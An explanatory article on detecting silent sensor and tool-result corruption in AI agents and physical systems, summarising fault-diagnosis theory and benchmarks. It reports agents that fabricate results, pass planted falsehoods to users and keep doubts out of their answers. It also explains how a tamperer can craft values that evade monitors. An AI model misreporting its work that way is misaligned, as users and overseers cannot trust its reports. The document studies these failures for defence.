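# Detecting silent sensor and input corruption in AI agents

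## What silent corruption is

An AI agent is a computer system that takes in information, decides what to do and acts, over many steps and with little human direction. Silent corruption occurs when an agent receives a wrong value that has the normal form and comes with no error signal. For example, suppose the wheel-speed sensor on a driverless delivery vehicle reads 3 km/h low. When the vehicle travels at 30 km/h, the sensor reports 27, which is an ordinary speed for a town street, so nothing flags it. The speed controller is set to hold 30, so it accelerates the vehicle until the sensor reports 30 and the true speed is 33. The navigation software multiplies reported speed by time, so after ten minutes at this speed it calculates that the vehicle has travelled 5 km when it has travelled 5.5. Stopping distance grows roughly with the square of speed, so the vehicle also needs about 21% more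 road to stop than its planner allows. The software has no bugs and calculates correctly from the wrong speed it receives.

The wheel-speed sensor is one of the vehicle's channels. A channel is any route by which information reaches an agent or passes inside it. Cameras and thermometers are channels, and so are an agent's written starting instructions, its memory of earlier steps, its internal computations, and the results of its tools, which are the outside programs and services it calls. Many current agents have no physical sensors. They run on large language models (LLMs), which read and write text, and they learn about the world through database queries, web pages and files. A query that returns a stock count 10% too low misleads such an agent much as the speed reading misleads the vehicle. Internal channels also go wrong in deployed products. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent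 issues* (2025) describes infrastructure bugs that degraded the answers of its LLM, Claude, and Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes a bug that kept deleting a coding agent's earlier reasoning.

A loud failure comes with a sign, such as an error message, a timeout or a missing value. If the cable to a vehicle's speed sensor breaks, the software gets no reading and can slow the vehicle down and call for help. In *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, Kraishan (2026) planted loud and silent faults in the tool results of LLM agents. In the loud cases, the tool timed out, disappeared or rejected the agent's request, each time with an error text. In the silent case, the call succeeded and returned a value of the right type and shape but with the wrong content. Agents treated loud failures as a problem in 91.3% of trials and silent ones in 58.8%. Once an agent accepts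 a wrong value, the error carries into its later steps. *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (2026) traces fabricated answers, in which an agent asserts a specific result it never obtained, to the agent accepting faulty data when it first receives it, before any retry.

Whether a fault is silent depends on both the value and the checks already in place. A speed reading of 400 km/h is a silent fault in a vehicle that accepts any number, but a vehicle that rejects speeds above 130 km/h would detect it.

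### The common fault types

*Sensor Fault Detection and Diagnosis* (Jombo, Zhang and Lu, 2024) lists nine kinds of sensor fault. Bias, drift, stuck values and excess noise can stay inside a sensor's normal range. Tool results can go wrong in further ways because they often contain lists and records. Kraishan mentions out-of-date values from a cache (a store of earlier results). Kraishan also planted lists with an item missing and records with a field replaced.

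| Fault | What happens | Example from the delivery vehicle |
|---|---|---|
| Bias | The reading is off by a constant amount | True speeds of 30, 40 and 50 km/h read as 27, 37 and 47 |
| Drift | The error grows slowly | At a steady 30 km/h, the reading falls by 0.1 a day and reaches 27 after a month |
| Stuck value | The reading stops changing | The vehicle slows from 30 to 10 km/h and the sensor still reads 30 |
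| Excess noise | The reading scatters more than it should | Readings of 30.1, 29.9 and 30.0 give way to 33, 26 and 31 |
| Stale value | A reading that was once right arrives too late | The traffic service returns 50 km/h for a road where traffic now moves at 15 |
| Dropped item | A list comes back incomplete | A route with 8 stops arrives with 7 |
| Plausible substitution | A different, believable value replaces the right one | House number 41 arrives as 14 |

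A stuck value and a stale value can look identical when they arrive, but the stale value was correct when it was recorded, and a timestamp can show that it is out of date. Drift is hard to detect because each day's reading is almost the same as the previous day's. The hard-over fault, in which the output jumps above the sensor's maximum, is among the easiest to detect on Jombo and colleagues' list because a simple range check catches it.

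The size of an error matters as well as its kind. In *Tools Fail*, Sun, Min and colleagues (2024) gave LLMs a broken calculator that returned 21, 205 or −25 for (2 + 3) × 5, all well-formed numbers. They also proposed treating an error as critical when the distance $d(o, o^*)$ between the tool's output $o$ and the correct output $o^*$ exceeds a threshold $\epsilon$, beyond which the result of the task gets worse. The threshold depends on the task rather than the sensor. A speed reading that is 3 km/h too low barely changes the estimated arrival time at a stop two streets away, but the same error in a braking calculation could make the vehicle hit the car in front.

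### Why the agent cannot see the fault from inside

If a vehicle's wheel sensor is its only evidence about speed, the vehicle cannot tell a correct reading of 30 km/h from one that is 3 km/h too low. Suppose it has no satellite positioning, no camera, and no estimate of how fast a given motor power should drive it. It receives the same stream of readings whether it is doing 30 with a sound sensor or 33 with a sensor that reads 3 low. Any procedure the agent runs on those readings, from a one-line rule to hours of reasoning, therefore gives the same output in both cases. If it raises an alarm when the sensor is corrupted, it also raises a false alarm when the sensor is sound. Adding randomness to the procedure doesn't help, because the chance of an alarm is still the same in both cases.

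Pasqualetti, Dörfler and Bullo (2012), in *Attack Detection and Identification in Cyber-Physical Systems*, state the condition exactly for physical systems with linear dynamics, a class that includes standard models of power networks. Write $y(x, u, t)$ for the measurements at time $t$ when the system starts in state $x$ and an unwanted signal $u$ acts on it. The signal is undetectable if and only if

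$$y(x_1, u, t) = y(x_2, 0, t)$$

for some pair of starting states $x_1$ and $x_2$ and at every time $t$. In words, a healthy system that started somewhere else would have produced the same measurements. For the vehicle, $x_1$ is a speed of 33 and $x_2$ a speed of 30.

The same limit holds for an agent that learns. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) studies agents whose reward, the score they try to raise, reaches them through a faulty channel. In one example, standing in the shower short-circuits a house robot's reward sensor, which then gives the maximum score. The robot cannot tell whether the shower reward is false, or whether it is genuine and the reward for baking cakes is false, because everything it has observed fits both explanations.

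Their proof pairs any world whose rewards lie between 0 and 1 with a mirror image, in which every true reward $r$ becomes $1 - r$ and the corruption turns it back into the score that the agent observed in the original world. The agent receives the same observations in both worlds, so it behaves the same way. Over $t$ steps its true rewards in the two worlds add up to $t$, so behaviour that earns $0.9t$ in one earns $0.1t$ in the other. Every strategy therefore has a worst-case shortfall at least half as large as that of the worst strategy available. Everitt and colleagues do not find this surprising, because the theorem allows every conceivable corruption, which leaves no connection between the true reward and the observed one.

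Detection therefore needs either another source of information or prior knowledge of what is possible. A satellite receiver would distinguish the vehicle's two worlds, since it would read 33 in the corrupted one and 30 in the sound one. Prior knowledge can reveal corruption without a second instrument. In an example from Sun and colleagues, a person multiplying 120 by 131 knows that the answer ends in zero and can reject 15,721 without calculating the product. Everitt and colleagues get their positive results by assuming that certain states are free of corruption and that at most $q$ of the others are corrupt.

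Assuming a limit on the number of simultaneous faults can greatly narrow the possible explanations for failed tests. *Monitoring of Perception Systems* (2022) describes a case with six possible faults and two diagnostic tests, both of which fail. Five combinations of faults would explain the result, but if at most two faults can be present at once, only one pair remains. This diagnosis can be wrong if the assumption is false. One of the excluded combinations consists of the other four faults, and if those are the actual faults, the diagnosis would identify two healthy parts as faulty.

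Some faults stay hidden until the system operates under conditions that reveal them. *Guaranteed Model-Based Fault Detection in Cyber-Physical Systems* (2016) gives the example of a valve with a fault that shows only when the valve closes. Until someone commands it to close, the faulty system behaves like a healthy one. An operator can reveal the fault by closing the valve on purpose. Similarly, a wheel sensor that cannot read above 40 km/h still reads correctly at 30.

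### Accidents and tampering

When a worn part or a bad calibration makes a speed sensor read 3 km/h low, the error does not depend on which checks the vehicle's software runs. Two sensors of different design are also unlikely to go wrong by the same amount at the same moment. But someone who tampers with the readings and knows the checks can pick values that pass them.

Suppose the vehicle raises an alarm when its wheel speed and satellite speed differ by more than 1 km/h. At a true speed of 33 km/h, a faulty wheel sensor that reads 30 triggers the alarm. Someone who can alter both channels can subtract 3 from each, and no alarm sounds because both read 30. In *False Data Injection Attacks against State Estimation in Electric Power Grids*, Liu, Ning and Reiter found this weakness in the way operators estimate the state of a grid from many meters. An attacker who knows the grid's configuration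 and can manipulate meters can inject errors that get past the operators' tests for bad measurements.

In the notation of Pasqualetti and colleagues, the sound readings are $y = Cx$, where $x$ is the true state and $C$ describes what each sensor measures. With one speed and two speed sensors, $C$ is the column $(1, 1)$. A false addition to the readings passes every check that uses readings from a single moment exactly when it equals $C\xi$ for some $\xi$, because the altered readings then match another possible true state. The addition $(-3, -3)$ has this form, with $\xi = -3$, but $(-3, 0)$ does not. An accident can also lower both readings together if one cause affects both channels, which engineers call a common-mode fault. A designer can look for shared causes of accidents in advance and remove them, but there is no fixed list of causes to remove when someone is tampering with the readings.

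Checking readings over time limits what a tamperer can do undetected. A sudden drop of 3 km/h without braking contradicts the physics of a vehicle, and a monitor (any procedure that watches channels and reports faults) can detect this if it has a model of how speed changes. Pasqualetti and colleagues show that the false signal must then fit the model at every instant. It may still go undetected if it stays within the random variation that the monitor expects. Deliberate tests, like closing the valve, are also less effective against a tamperer. A secret test signal exposes a replay attack, in which the tamperer plays back a recording of normal readings, but for linear systems it doesn't change whether some undetectable attack exists.

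That analysis assumes a worst case, in which the attacker has unlimited computing power and knows the whole system, including its exact state at all times. Few real attackers come close. The result still shows that a monitor can catch nearly every random fault and miss every value chosen to evade it. The assumption that few channels are bad is also weaker under attack, because the number of bad channels then depends on how many the attacker can reach. One source that the attacker cannot reach is more useful than several that share a network.

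### Four measures of a monitor

The detection rate is the share of real faults that a monitor reports. The false alarm rate is how often it reports a fault when there is none. Neither rate means much alone, since a monitor that always sounds the alarm has a perfect detection rate. If a vehicle at 33 with a bad sensor and a vehicle at 30 with a good one give the monitor identical information, the detection rate in the first case must equal the false alarm rate in the second.

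When faults are rare, even a low false alarm rate can make most of a monitor's alarms false. For example, suppose a monitor has a detection rate of 90% and a false alarm rate of 5%. Over 10 trips with the bad speed sensor and 1,000 trips with a sound one, it would flag 9 of the faulty trips and 50 of the sound ones, so about 85% of its alarms would be false.

Detection delay is the time between the start of a fault and the monitor's report of it, during which the agent keeps acting on the wrong value. If the speed sensor drifts by 0.1 km/h a day and the monitor reports a fault at a difference of 2 km/h, the delay is 20 days. Lowering the threshold to 1 km/h cuts the delay to 10 days, but ordinary noise will then cause more false alarms.

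Isolation means working out which channel is wrong once a disagreement has been detected. *Active Fault Isolation for Discrete Event Systems* (2023) calls a system diagnosable if observations reveal within a bounded number of events that a fault has occurred, and isolatable if they also reveal, within such a bound, which type of fault it was. If a vehicle has a wheel speed of 30 and a satellite speed of 33, it can detect a fault but not isolate it, because a wheel sensor reading 3 low and a satellite receiver reading 3 high explain the readings equally well. Pasqualetti and colleagues show that some set of $k$ bad channels can be impossible to isolate exactly when some set of at most $2k$ bad channels can go undetected. With two speed sensors, identical errors in both go undetected, so it can be impossible to isolate one bad sensor. With three, only identical errors in all three go undetected,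 so a single bad sensor can be isolated.

Comparing sensors with one another does not show whether a fault lies in a sensor or in the machine. Jombo and colleagues say that telling the two apart is the most significant challenge in the field. If the measured wheel speed is lower than expected from the motor power, the sensor may be reading low, or it may be right and a dragging brake may be slowing the vehicle.

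## How often agents notice a wrong value unaided

An agent already monitors its own inputs to some extent. Without any extra software, it may remark on a tool result that gives a stock count of −40 and repeat the query. A developer deciding whether to add a monitor therefore needs to know the agent's own detection rate and false alarm rate. To measure both, the developer can run a set of tasks with working tools, run them again with a wrong value planted in one tool result, and count how often the agent treats that result as a problem in each set of runs.

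### One planted fault per task

Kraishan used this procedure on 24 multi-step tasks from the Berkeley Function-Calling Leaderboard, a public test of tool use. The tasks run in simulated environments, such as a file system, a trading account or a car's controls. Agents attempted each task with working tools, with each of the three loud faults (a timeout, a missing tool and a rejected call) and with the silent fault. For the silent fault, the test software changed a number by 20 to 60%, dropped an item from a list or replaced a field. Each fault occurred once, and later calls worked normally. The silent fault changed only what the agent read, so the underlying files or account stayed correct.

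The six models formed three pairs, each with an ordinary model and a reasoning model, which works through a problem in writing before it answers. The pairs were Claude Haiku 4.5 without and with extended thinking, DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1, and two versions of Qwen3. Each model tried every combination of task and condition twice, and the Claude pair did a second round with a changed prompt, for a total of 1,920 trials. In 226 trials the fault never took effect, mostly because the agent never called the affected tool, which left 1,694 to analyse.

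To code whether an agent had noticed a fault, Kraishan gave another LLM the tool call, its result and what the agent wrote next. The LLM marked whether the agent treated the result as a problem, without being told whether the trial contained a fault. Kraishan also coded a sample by hand and agreed with the LLM on 85.9% of the 92 trials that both had coded. An agent that doubted a value but wrote nothing about it counted as not noticing.

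| What the tool returned | Trials | Agent treated it as a problem | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| An explicit error | 936 | 91.3% | 88.3–94.1% |
| A silent wrong value | 374 | 58.8% | 45.7–71.2% |
| A correct result | 306 | 26.8% | 17.8–36.5% |

The rates for the three loud faults were within a percentage point of each other, even though a timeout calls for a retry and a missing tool calls for a new plan. Kraishan concludes that agents respond more to the error message than to the content of a result. They do read the content to some extent, since they complained about wrong values 32 percentage points more often than about correct ones. That difference measures their skill better than the 58.8% does, because an agent that complained at random would complain equally often about wrong and correct values.

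Some planted values were also much easier to catch than others. A fuel level above the tank's capacity conflicts with information the agent already has, but a share price that is 20% too high may not, and then even a careful agent could not detect it. The 58.8% is an average over both kinds of value, and its interval is wide because the same 24 tasks recur throughout.

### What a complaint is worth

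Kraishan planted a silent fault in a fifth of the trials, but corrupted results are probably much rarer in normal use. Suppose that 1% of tool results are corrupted and that an agent reads 10,000 of them. It would complain about 59 of the 100 corrupted results and about 2,653 of the 9,900 sound ones. The share of its complaints that are right would be

$$\frac{0.01 \times 0.588}{0.01 \times 0.588 + 0.99 \times 0.268} \approx 0.022,$$

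or about 2%. The uncertainty in the measured rates does not change this much. The most favourable ends of the two intervals give about 4%, and the least favourable give about 1%.

If 1% of results are corrupted, a complaint from the agent raises the chance that a given result is corrupted to about 2%, and no complaint lowers it to about 0.6%. For half of the complaints to be right, either 31% of all results would have to be corrupted or the false alarm rate would have to fall from 26.8% to about 0.6%. A developer who stopped the agent at every complaint would interrupt it on more than a quarter of all results. Complaints might still be useful to trigger a quick second check, such as querying another source.

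### Noticing, changing course and recovering

Kraishan also found that reasoning models noticed faults less often than their non-reasoning counterparts, by 9.3 points across 450 matched pairs of trials. The gap was largest for Qwen3, at 16.6 points, and too small to be statistically reliable for DeepSeek. Reasoning models were 10.4 points more likely to change their next action after a fault, but the two kinds of model recovered about equally often.

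Recovery here means that the files, account or vehicle ended in the same state as when the same model did the task without a fault. This measure is noisy, since two fault-free runs ended in the same state only 63.3% of the time. Agents that received a silent wrong value matched the fault-free state in 60.4% of trials, which is within this noise. A missing tool was the only fault that clearly reduced recovery, to 39.9%.

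Noticing a fault was only weakly associated with recovering from it. Among faults of the same type, the odds of recovery were about 1.5 times higher when the agent noticed, but the ratio fell to 1.29 and was no longer statistically significant once Kraishan also accounted for which model was running. Across all fault types, agents recovered in 55.6% of the trials in which they noticed the fault and 55.7% of those in which they didn't. These overall rates are misleading because silent faults were both the hardest to notice and among the easiest to recover from.

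If an agent reads a wrong account balance and reports it to the user, the trial still counts as a recovery because the account itself is unchanged. These figures therefore don't show that missing a silent fault is harmless.

### Larger and newer models

Kraishan's six models were not among the strongest of late 2026, but studies of larger and newer models found the same weakness. *When Tools Fail* (Zhu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) introduced ToolMaze, a set of 400 tasks that each model attempts with working tools and under four kinds of fault. The faults are either explicit or silent, and affect either only the first call to a tool or every call. With working tools, Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed 77% of the tasks and Gemini 3.1 Pro completed 71%. When only the first call to one tool silently returned a wrong value, they completed 5.75% and 6.75%, although calling the tool again would have returned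 the correct value.

In ToolMaze, nine models recovered on average from 81% of one-time explicit errors but only about 28% of one-time silent ones, even though the prompt warned them about tool failures. Recovery requires the agent to retry, find another route or abandon an impossible task, so a low rate can reflect a poor response to an error the agent noticed, as well as a failure to notice it. Among six models with published weights, a tenfold increase in size was associated with about 18 more percentage points of task success under normal conditions, but only 5 more points of recovery.

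In *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, Yang, Song and colleagues (2026) measured how often agents repeated planted falsehoods in their final answers. They gave 14 models factual questions and a web search tool, then altered the search results. For a question about the German chancellor, for instance, the results named a former one. The models repeated the planted answer 68.0% of the time on average. They repeated 40.1% of the false claims planted in another LLM's summaries and 35.5% of the wrong numbers planted in the output of a code-running tool.

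On a subset of the search questions, GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.6 repeated the planted answer about half the time. They repeated it even on 33 to 40% of the questions they had answered correctly without searching, where they didn't have to rely on the search.

Dip, Ouyang and Motlhabi (2026), in *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures*, tested three more recent OpenAI models, GPT-5.6 Sol, Terra and Luna. Agents had to find how many of 400 catalogue records met two or three conditions, and the catalogue returned only a number. In the faulty runs, the catalogue returned a wrong count, for example by ignoring one condition, and repeated it if the agent asked again. Sol reported a wrong count in 89.4% of these runs, Terra in 62.3% and Luna in 59.0%. Sol was also the most accurate of the three when the catalogue worked, at 98.6%,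 so being good at the task didn't make it more likely to notice a wrong count.

The wrong count in this test contains no clue that it is wrong, so the agent could only have found the fault by asking further questions, such as whether the counts for "tumour" and "not tumour" add up to the total.

Similar faults occur in real services. Dip and colleagues sent slightly wrong filter names to 15 public research databases, and 10 ignored the filter and returned the unfiltered count. The chemistry database ChEMBL returned 2,921,148 instead of 4,225. When the researchers gave agents documentation with one such error for nine databases, the three GPT-5.6 models reported a wrong count in 57.8% of runs. They made no mistakes with correct documentation. Developers had released stronger models by October 2026, so these rates may not hold for the best agents.

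### Doubts that do not reach the user

An agent can notice a conflict without mentioning it in its final answer. Yang and colleagues examined the written reasoning of two Qwen3 models in runs where the models had repeated a wrong number from the code-running tool. The reasoning mentioned a conflict in 88 to 96% of these runs and contained the correct number in 64 to 73%. Other models mentioned conflicts less often, and two small GPT-5.4 models did so in under 15% of runs. Across all 14 models, when final answers repeated planted content from the search or code tools, only 4.2% of them warned the user.

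The models' internal activity also differed between correct and corrupted results. Yang and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the activations (the numbers a model computes internally as it reads) of three models just after a code result arrived. The classifier scored at least 0.993 at separating correct from corrupted results, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. So at least for arithmetic, which these models can often do themselves, a model's activations can distinguish a wrong value from a correct one even when the model passes the wrong value on.

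Six models adopted 40.2% of the wrong numbers that came from the code-running tool, but only 1.8% when the same outputs appeared in the user's message. The two setups also differed in other ways, including the agent's access to tools, so the source of the numbers may not fully explain the gap.

Even an explicit warning often fails to change the answer. Dip and colleagues had software check each count and tell the agent when one failed. Seven open-weight models still reported the number in 64.4% of the runs with a warning. Their stated confidence fell from 1.00 to 0.43, which suggests they took in the warning. In runs with a warning, a short instruction allowing the answer "cannot be determined" reduced wrong answers from 70.1% to 18.2%. The effect varied greatly between models, with wrong answers ranging from 0% to 59%.

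These results may help explain why two studies disagree about reasoning models. Kraishan found that the reasoning version of Qwen3 noticed fewer faults than the ordinary one. Yang and colleagues found that reasoning lowered the share of planted search answers that Qwen3 repeated, from 75.7% to 57.7% in the larger model and from 81.9% to 63.1% in the smaller. If a model questions a value only in its private reasoning and then changes its action without mentioning why, a judge that looks for doubts in its messages will miss them. Kraishan's reasoning models did change their actions more often, which fits this explanation, but neither study tested it. A developer can avoid the problem by recording the agent's reasoning, next action and final answer separately.

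### Telling the agent that its tools can fail

A warning in the prompt is easy to add, and early results were promising. Sun and colleagues gave five LLMs 300 arithmetic problems along with incorrect answers from a broken calculator. The models often copied the wrong answer and invented a justification for it. The researchers then added a disclaimer that the tool can be wrong and that the model should check its output. The disclaimer raised GPT-3.5's accuracy from 46% to 81% when the model reasoned step by step. GPT-4 already scored 86% and rose only to 89%.

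The researchers also asked the models to accept or reject the calculator's answers, half of which were correct. GPT-4 was right 92% of the time even without a disclaimer. With a disclaimer, smaller models rejected more answers, including many correct ones. Rejections depended more on how many digits had changed than on the size of the error, and they were much rarer when the correct answer was above a million.

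In the second round, Kraishan tried a similar remedy with the Claude pair, adding a line that asked the agent to check briefly after every call whether the result was what it expected. Detection of silent faults went from 60.6% to 59.6%. Kraishan suggests that the two studies' results differ because Sun and colleagues' models judged a single output on request, while the agents had to notice a problem mid-task while following a plan.

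This is plausible, but other results don't fit it well. Sun and colleagues also ran a test in ALFRED, a simulation of a robot following household instructions. Two models that read both images and text judged whether an object detector had labelled a scene correctly and whether the robot's next planned action would work. They too judged one output at a time, yet the disclaimer changed their scores by more than two points in only one of eight comparisons. The best scores were 69 out of 100 for judging the detector and 65 for judging the planner, on a measure that penalises both missed errors and false alarms. The ToolMaze results don't fit either, because a warning considerably helped agents that were in the middle of a task.

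| Test | Instruction | Measure | Without | With |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sun and colleagues, GPT-3.5 | The tool can be wrong, so verify its output | Correct answers | 46% | 81% |
| Kraishan, Claude Haiku 4.5 pair | Check each result briefly | Silent faults noticed | 60.6% | 59.6% |
| Zhu and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Tools can fail, and these are ways to recover | Tasks completed after a one-time silent fault | 5.75% | 27.75% |
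| Yang and colleagues, six models with web search | Verify conflicting results with more tool calls | Planted answers repeated | 75.4% | 70.0% |
| Dip and colleagues, seven models | Be cautious, and say so if the count cannot be determined | Wrong counts reported | 74.0% | 73.3% |

Two other differences seem to matter more than whether the agent is in mid-task. One is whether the agent has anything to compare the value with. GPT-3.5 could do much of the arithmetic itself, so a reminder to verify gave it a reason to do so. The agents counting catalogue records had no such ability, and the reminder had almost no effect.

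The instructions also differed in content. The ToolMaze prompt described possible failures and ways to recover, whereas Kraishan's line asked only for a brief check. Kraishan's standard prompt already told agents to keep working toward the goal if a tool behaved unexpectedly, so the new line had less to add. The null result comes from one prompt and two closely related models, and Kraishan cautions against drawing conclusions from it about prompting in general.

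### Ignoring a correct result

An agent can also make the opposite mistake and reject a correct tool result. *ToolFailBench* (Soni, 2026) tested 19 models on 750 questions in finance, medicine, law, cybersecurity and real estate. The tool's answer to each question differed from the value a model had probably memorised, and the model was supposed to use the tool's answer. Most models rarely ignored that answer once they had called the tool. Grok-4.3 did so on 1.7% of the questions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 4.4% and GPT-5.4 Mini on 5.5%. The rate was 11.2% for Llama-3.1-70B and 30.4% for the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B.

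The models did worst in finance. A stricter count required the tool's value to appear in the answer and left out the two Llama models. By that count, the median model ignored 12.2% of finance results and 0.7% of cybersecurity results. Soni suggests that share prices and market values the models remember compete with the figures from the tool.

Other agents follow their own reasoning more often. *When to Trust Tools?* (2026) examined more than 32,000 cases in which models used tools to work on mathematics problems. In 40 to 60% of the cases with wrong answers, the model's reasoning conflicted with the tool's output, and the model followed its own reasoning in over half of those conflicts.

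In both Soni's test and the web search test of Yang and colleagues, a tool returns a believable value that contradicts the model's memory. The tool is right in Soni's test and wrong in the web search test, so the two reward opposite behaviour. An agent that always believed its tools would never ignore a result in Soni's test, but it would repeat every planted answer in the web search test. If a tool returns a different share price from the one a model remembers, the model cannot tell from memory alone whether the price has moved or the tool is wrong.

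Making an agent more sceptical can reduce its accuracy when its tools work. Yang and colleagues tested a prompt instructing six models to compare tool results with their own knowledge. The share of wrong answers planted in search results that the models repeated fell from 75.4% to 67.6%, but their accuracy with correct search results also fell, from 94.2% to 90.9%. With another prompt, which instructed the models to make more tool calls, that accuracy stayed at 94.2%, but they still repeated 70.0% of the planted answers.

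## Listing the channels and what can check each one

Since a monitor needs something to compare each value with, a developer can first work out which comparisons are possible by going through the agent's channels one at a time:

1. List every channel the agent relies on, including its instructions, memory and tools.
2. Write down the harm that a wrong value in the channel would do.
3. Write down what else carries information about the same quantity.
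4. Look for any cause that could corrupt both in the same way.

For the delivery vehicle, part of the result might look like this.

| Channel | Harm if it is wrong | What else bears on it | What could corrupt both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wheel speed | The vehicle brakes too late | Satellite speed, or the speed expected from motor power | Software that calibrates the wheel sensor against satellite speed |
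| Satellite position | It drives down the wrong street | Distance and direction travelled since the last known position | A wrong starting position from the same receiver |
| Front camera | It hits a pedestrian | Radar | Snow or mud over the front of the vehicle |
| Battery charge | It stops in mid-route | Energy drawn since the last full charge | A current sensor that feeds both calculations |
| List of stops | A customer gets no parcel | Number of parcels on board | An order missing from the depot's database |

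The last column takes the most work because a shared cause can lie far upstream of the two readings. Suppose the vehicle's software keeps adjusting the wheel sensor to match the satellite speed. If the satellite speed reads 10% low for long enough, the wheel speed will also read 10% low, and comparing them won't reveal the error. The developer can find such links by tracing each value back through software, wiring, power supplies and data suppliers to see whether the two paths meet.

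The same procedure works for an agent that books travel through tools and has no physical sensors.

| Channel | Harm if it is wrong | What else bears on it | What could corrupt both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fare | The user overpays | The price on the airline's own site | An out-of-date cache that feeds both |
| Departure time | The user misses the flight | Arrival time minus flight duration | A time-zone error in the timetable behind both times |
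| Room availability | The user has nowhere to sleep | A phone call to the hotel | The hotel's booking system, if staff read the answer from it |
| Travel dates in memory | The agent books the wrong week | The user's original message | A wrong date in that message |
| Payment result | The agent pays twice | The bank's list of transactions | A delay that keeps the payment out of both |

Two fare websites that buy their data from the same supplier count as one source. If the third column is empty for a channel, no monitor can check that channel. The developer can then add a source or limit what the agent may do based on that channel alone, such as by requiring the user's approval before a payment.

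### Kinds of redundancy

The most direct check, and usually the most expensive, is a second sensor that measures the same quantity. The Airbus A320 family has three Pitot tubes, which measure the pressure of the oncoming air to help determine airspeed. It also has three vanes that measure the angle of attack, the angle at which the air meets the aircraft (Lopes, Travé-Massuyès and colleagues, 2024, *A Review of Fault Diagnosis Techniques Applied to Aircraft Air Data Sensors*). Comparing duplicate sensors doesn't require a model of how the aircraft flies, but each extra sensor adds weight and maintenance. For a software agent, the equivalent is a second data supplier, which adds fees and delay.

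Analytical redundancy replaces the extra sensor with a calculation from other measurements. The difference between the reported and calculated values is the residual, and a statistical test can check whether it is too large to be noise. This costs less than new hardware, but its accuracy is limited by the model used in the calculation. Lopes and colleagues compare two kinds of aircraft model. A kinematic model relates speeds, accelerations and rotations without calculating forces. It is simple, but it does not easily show which of the two pressures used to calculate airspeed is wrong. A dynamic model adds lift and sometimes engine thrust, so it can check each pressure separately. However, it needs aerodynamic coefficients that change with the aircraft's configuration and speed.

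Physical and accounting limits take even less work to check. A connecting flight cannot leave before the previous one lands, and the items on a hotel bill must add up to the total. *Robust Air Data Sensor Fault Diagnosis With Enhanced Fault Sensitivity* (Wan, Keviczky and Verhaegen, 2016) shows that limits can also make a model more sensitive to airspeed sensor faults. Suppose an aircraft flies at 300 knots in still air and its airspeed sensor reads 150. Its ground speed is also 300 knots, so a model with no wind limit can explain the reading by a 150-knot tailwind, and the residual stays small. If the model allows winds of at most 120 knots, 30 knots remain unexplained. The limit doesn't help detect smaller faults, which a permitted wind can still explain.

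Checking a value against its own history requires no other source. Lopes and colleagues describe a monitor for an unmanned seaplane whose Pitot tubes tended to get blocked with water. The monitor looked for a signal stuck at its limit and for unusual changes in the signal's variance. They consider such checks simple and reliable but often not sensitive enough to use alone. For example, a slow drift can go unnoticed.

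Occasionally comparing a sensor with a trusted outside measurement can catch drift. For example, the delivery vehicle could drive a measured 100 metres at the depot every night. If its wheel sensor reads 27 km/h at a true speed of 30, it would record only 90 metres. The measured track shares few causes of error with the vehicle's own instruments. But this check would miss a fault that starts in the morning until that night, so it works best for faults that develop slowly and as a test of the faster checks.

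### Voting

Comparing two sources can reveal a disagreement, and a third can settle it if only one source is bad. In general, a majority vote among $2f+1$ sources can tolerate up to $f$ bad ones, because at least $f+1$ sound sources will agree to within their noise and at most $f$ bad ones can agree on a different value. With only $2f$ sources, the $f$ bad ones could all report the same wrong value and tie the vote.

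A simple way to vote among numeric readings is to take the median, the middle value. If the vehicle is moving at 33 km/h and three speed sensors read 33, 33 and 30, the median is 33 but the average is 32. As long as most sensors are sound, the bad ones cannot push the median outside the range of the sound readings.

Voting among redundant sources gets weaker as sources fail. *Distributed Fault-Tolerant Avionic Systems* (2010) describes aircraft systems that start with four parallel computing lanes and drop to three and then two as faults occur. Once two remain, the system can detect a disagreement but cannot settle it by voting.

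Voting works best when failures are independent. Suppose each sensor has a 1% chance of being wrong on a given trip. The chance that at least two of three are wrong is

$$3(0.01)^2(0.99) + (0.01)^3 \approx 0.0003,$$

or 3 trips in 10,000. With five sensors, the chance that at least three are wrong falls to about 1 in 100,000. Now add a single cause, such as ice, that has a 0.1% chance of corrupting all the sensors in the same way. The chance of a wrong majority rises to about 13 in 10,000 with three sensors and 10 in 10,000 with five. The two extra sensors made independent failures of the vote 30 times rarer, but they reduce the total by only about a fifth.

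### When one cause corrupts several sensors

Common-mode faults are a practical problem in aircraft air-data sensors. Lopes and colleagues list these causes. Ice can block several probes at once, lightning can melt them, and damage to the nose can disturb the air around them. Maintenance staff can also forget to remove the covers from the Pitot tubes, which leaves the pressure readings stuck at a wrong value. EASA, the European Union's aviation safety agency, warns that a shared cause can affect several air-data values consistently and get past current cross-checks.

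If the same fault affects two of three sensors, voting discards the only correct reading. This happened in a fatal Airbus accident in 2008, when two angle-of-attack sensors that had stopped moving outvoted the working one, according to the aviation site satcom.guru (2019).

Comparing each sensor with a prediction can identify the faulty ones even when they are the majority. *Implementation of real-time moving horizon estimation* (Wan and Keviczky, 2016) tested this in an Airbus simulator. The system used measurements such as ground speed, pitch and acceleration to predict the angle of attack and airspeed, then checked the three angle-of-attack sensors and three airspeed sensors against those predictions. In all eight test scenarios, at least two airspeed sensors failed together, and in four scenarios two angle-of-attack sensors also failed.

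The system found every faulty sensor, usually within half a second. In one scenario, two stuck airspeed sensors went undetected for 23 seconds because Wan and Keviczky had set the alarm threshold high enough to avoid false alarms. The system raised no false alarms in eight fault-free runs, but eight runs are too few to show that its false-alarm rate is low. A monitor that raised a false alarm in 30% of runs would still have about a 6% chance of raising none in eight.

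In another scenario, all three airspeed sensors failed. The system detected this in 0.37 seconds, but its airspeed estimate was then wrong by 42 knots on average and by up to 74. Calculating airspeed from ground speed requires knowing the wind, and the system had been using the airspeed sensors to estimate the wind, so it no longer had enough information to replace their readings.

*An Analytical Redundancy Framework for Detecting Common-Cause Failures* reports recovering airspeed in simulation even with faults in all the physical sensors. The method runs three estimators in parallel, one for each set of sensors, and takes the median. But the faults differed between sensors, so the test doesn't show that the method would withstand the same error in every sensor.

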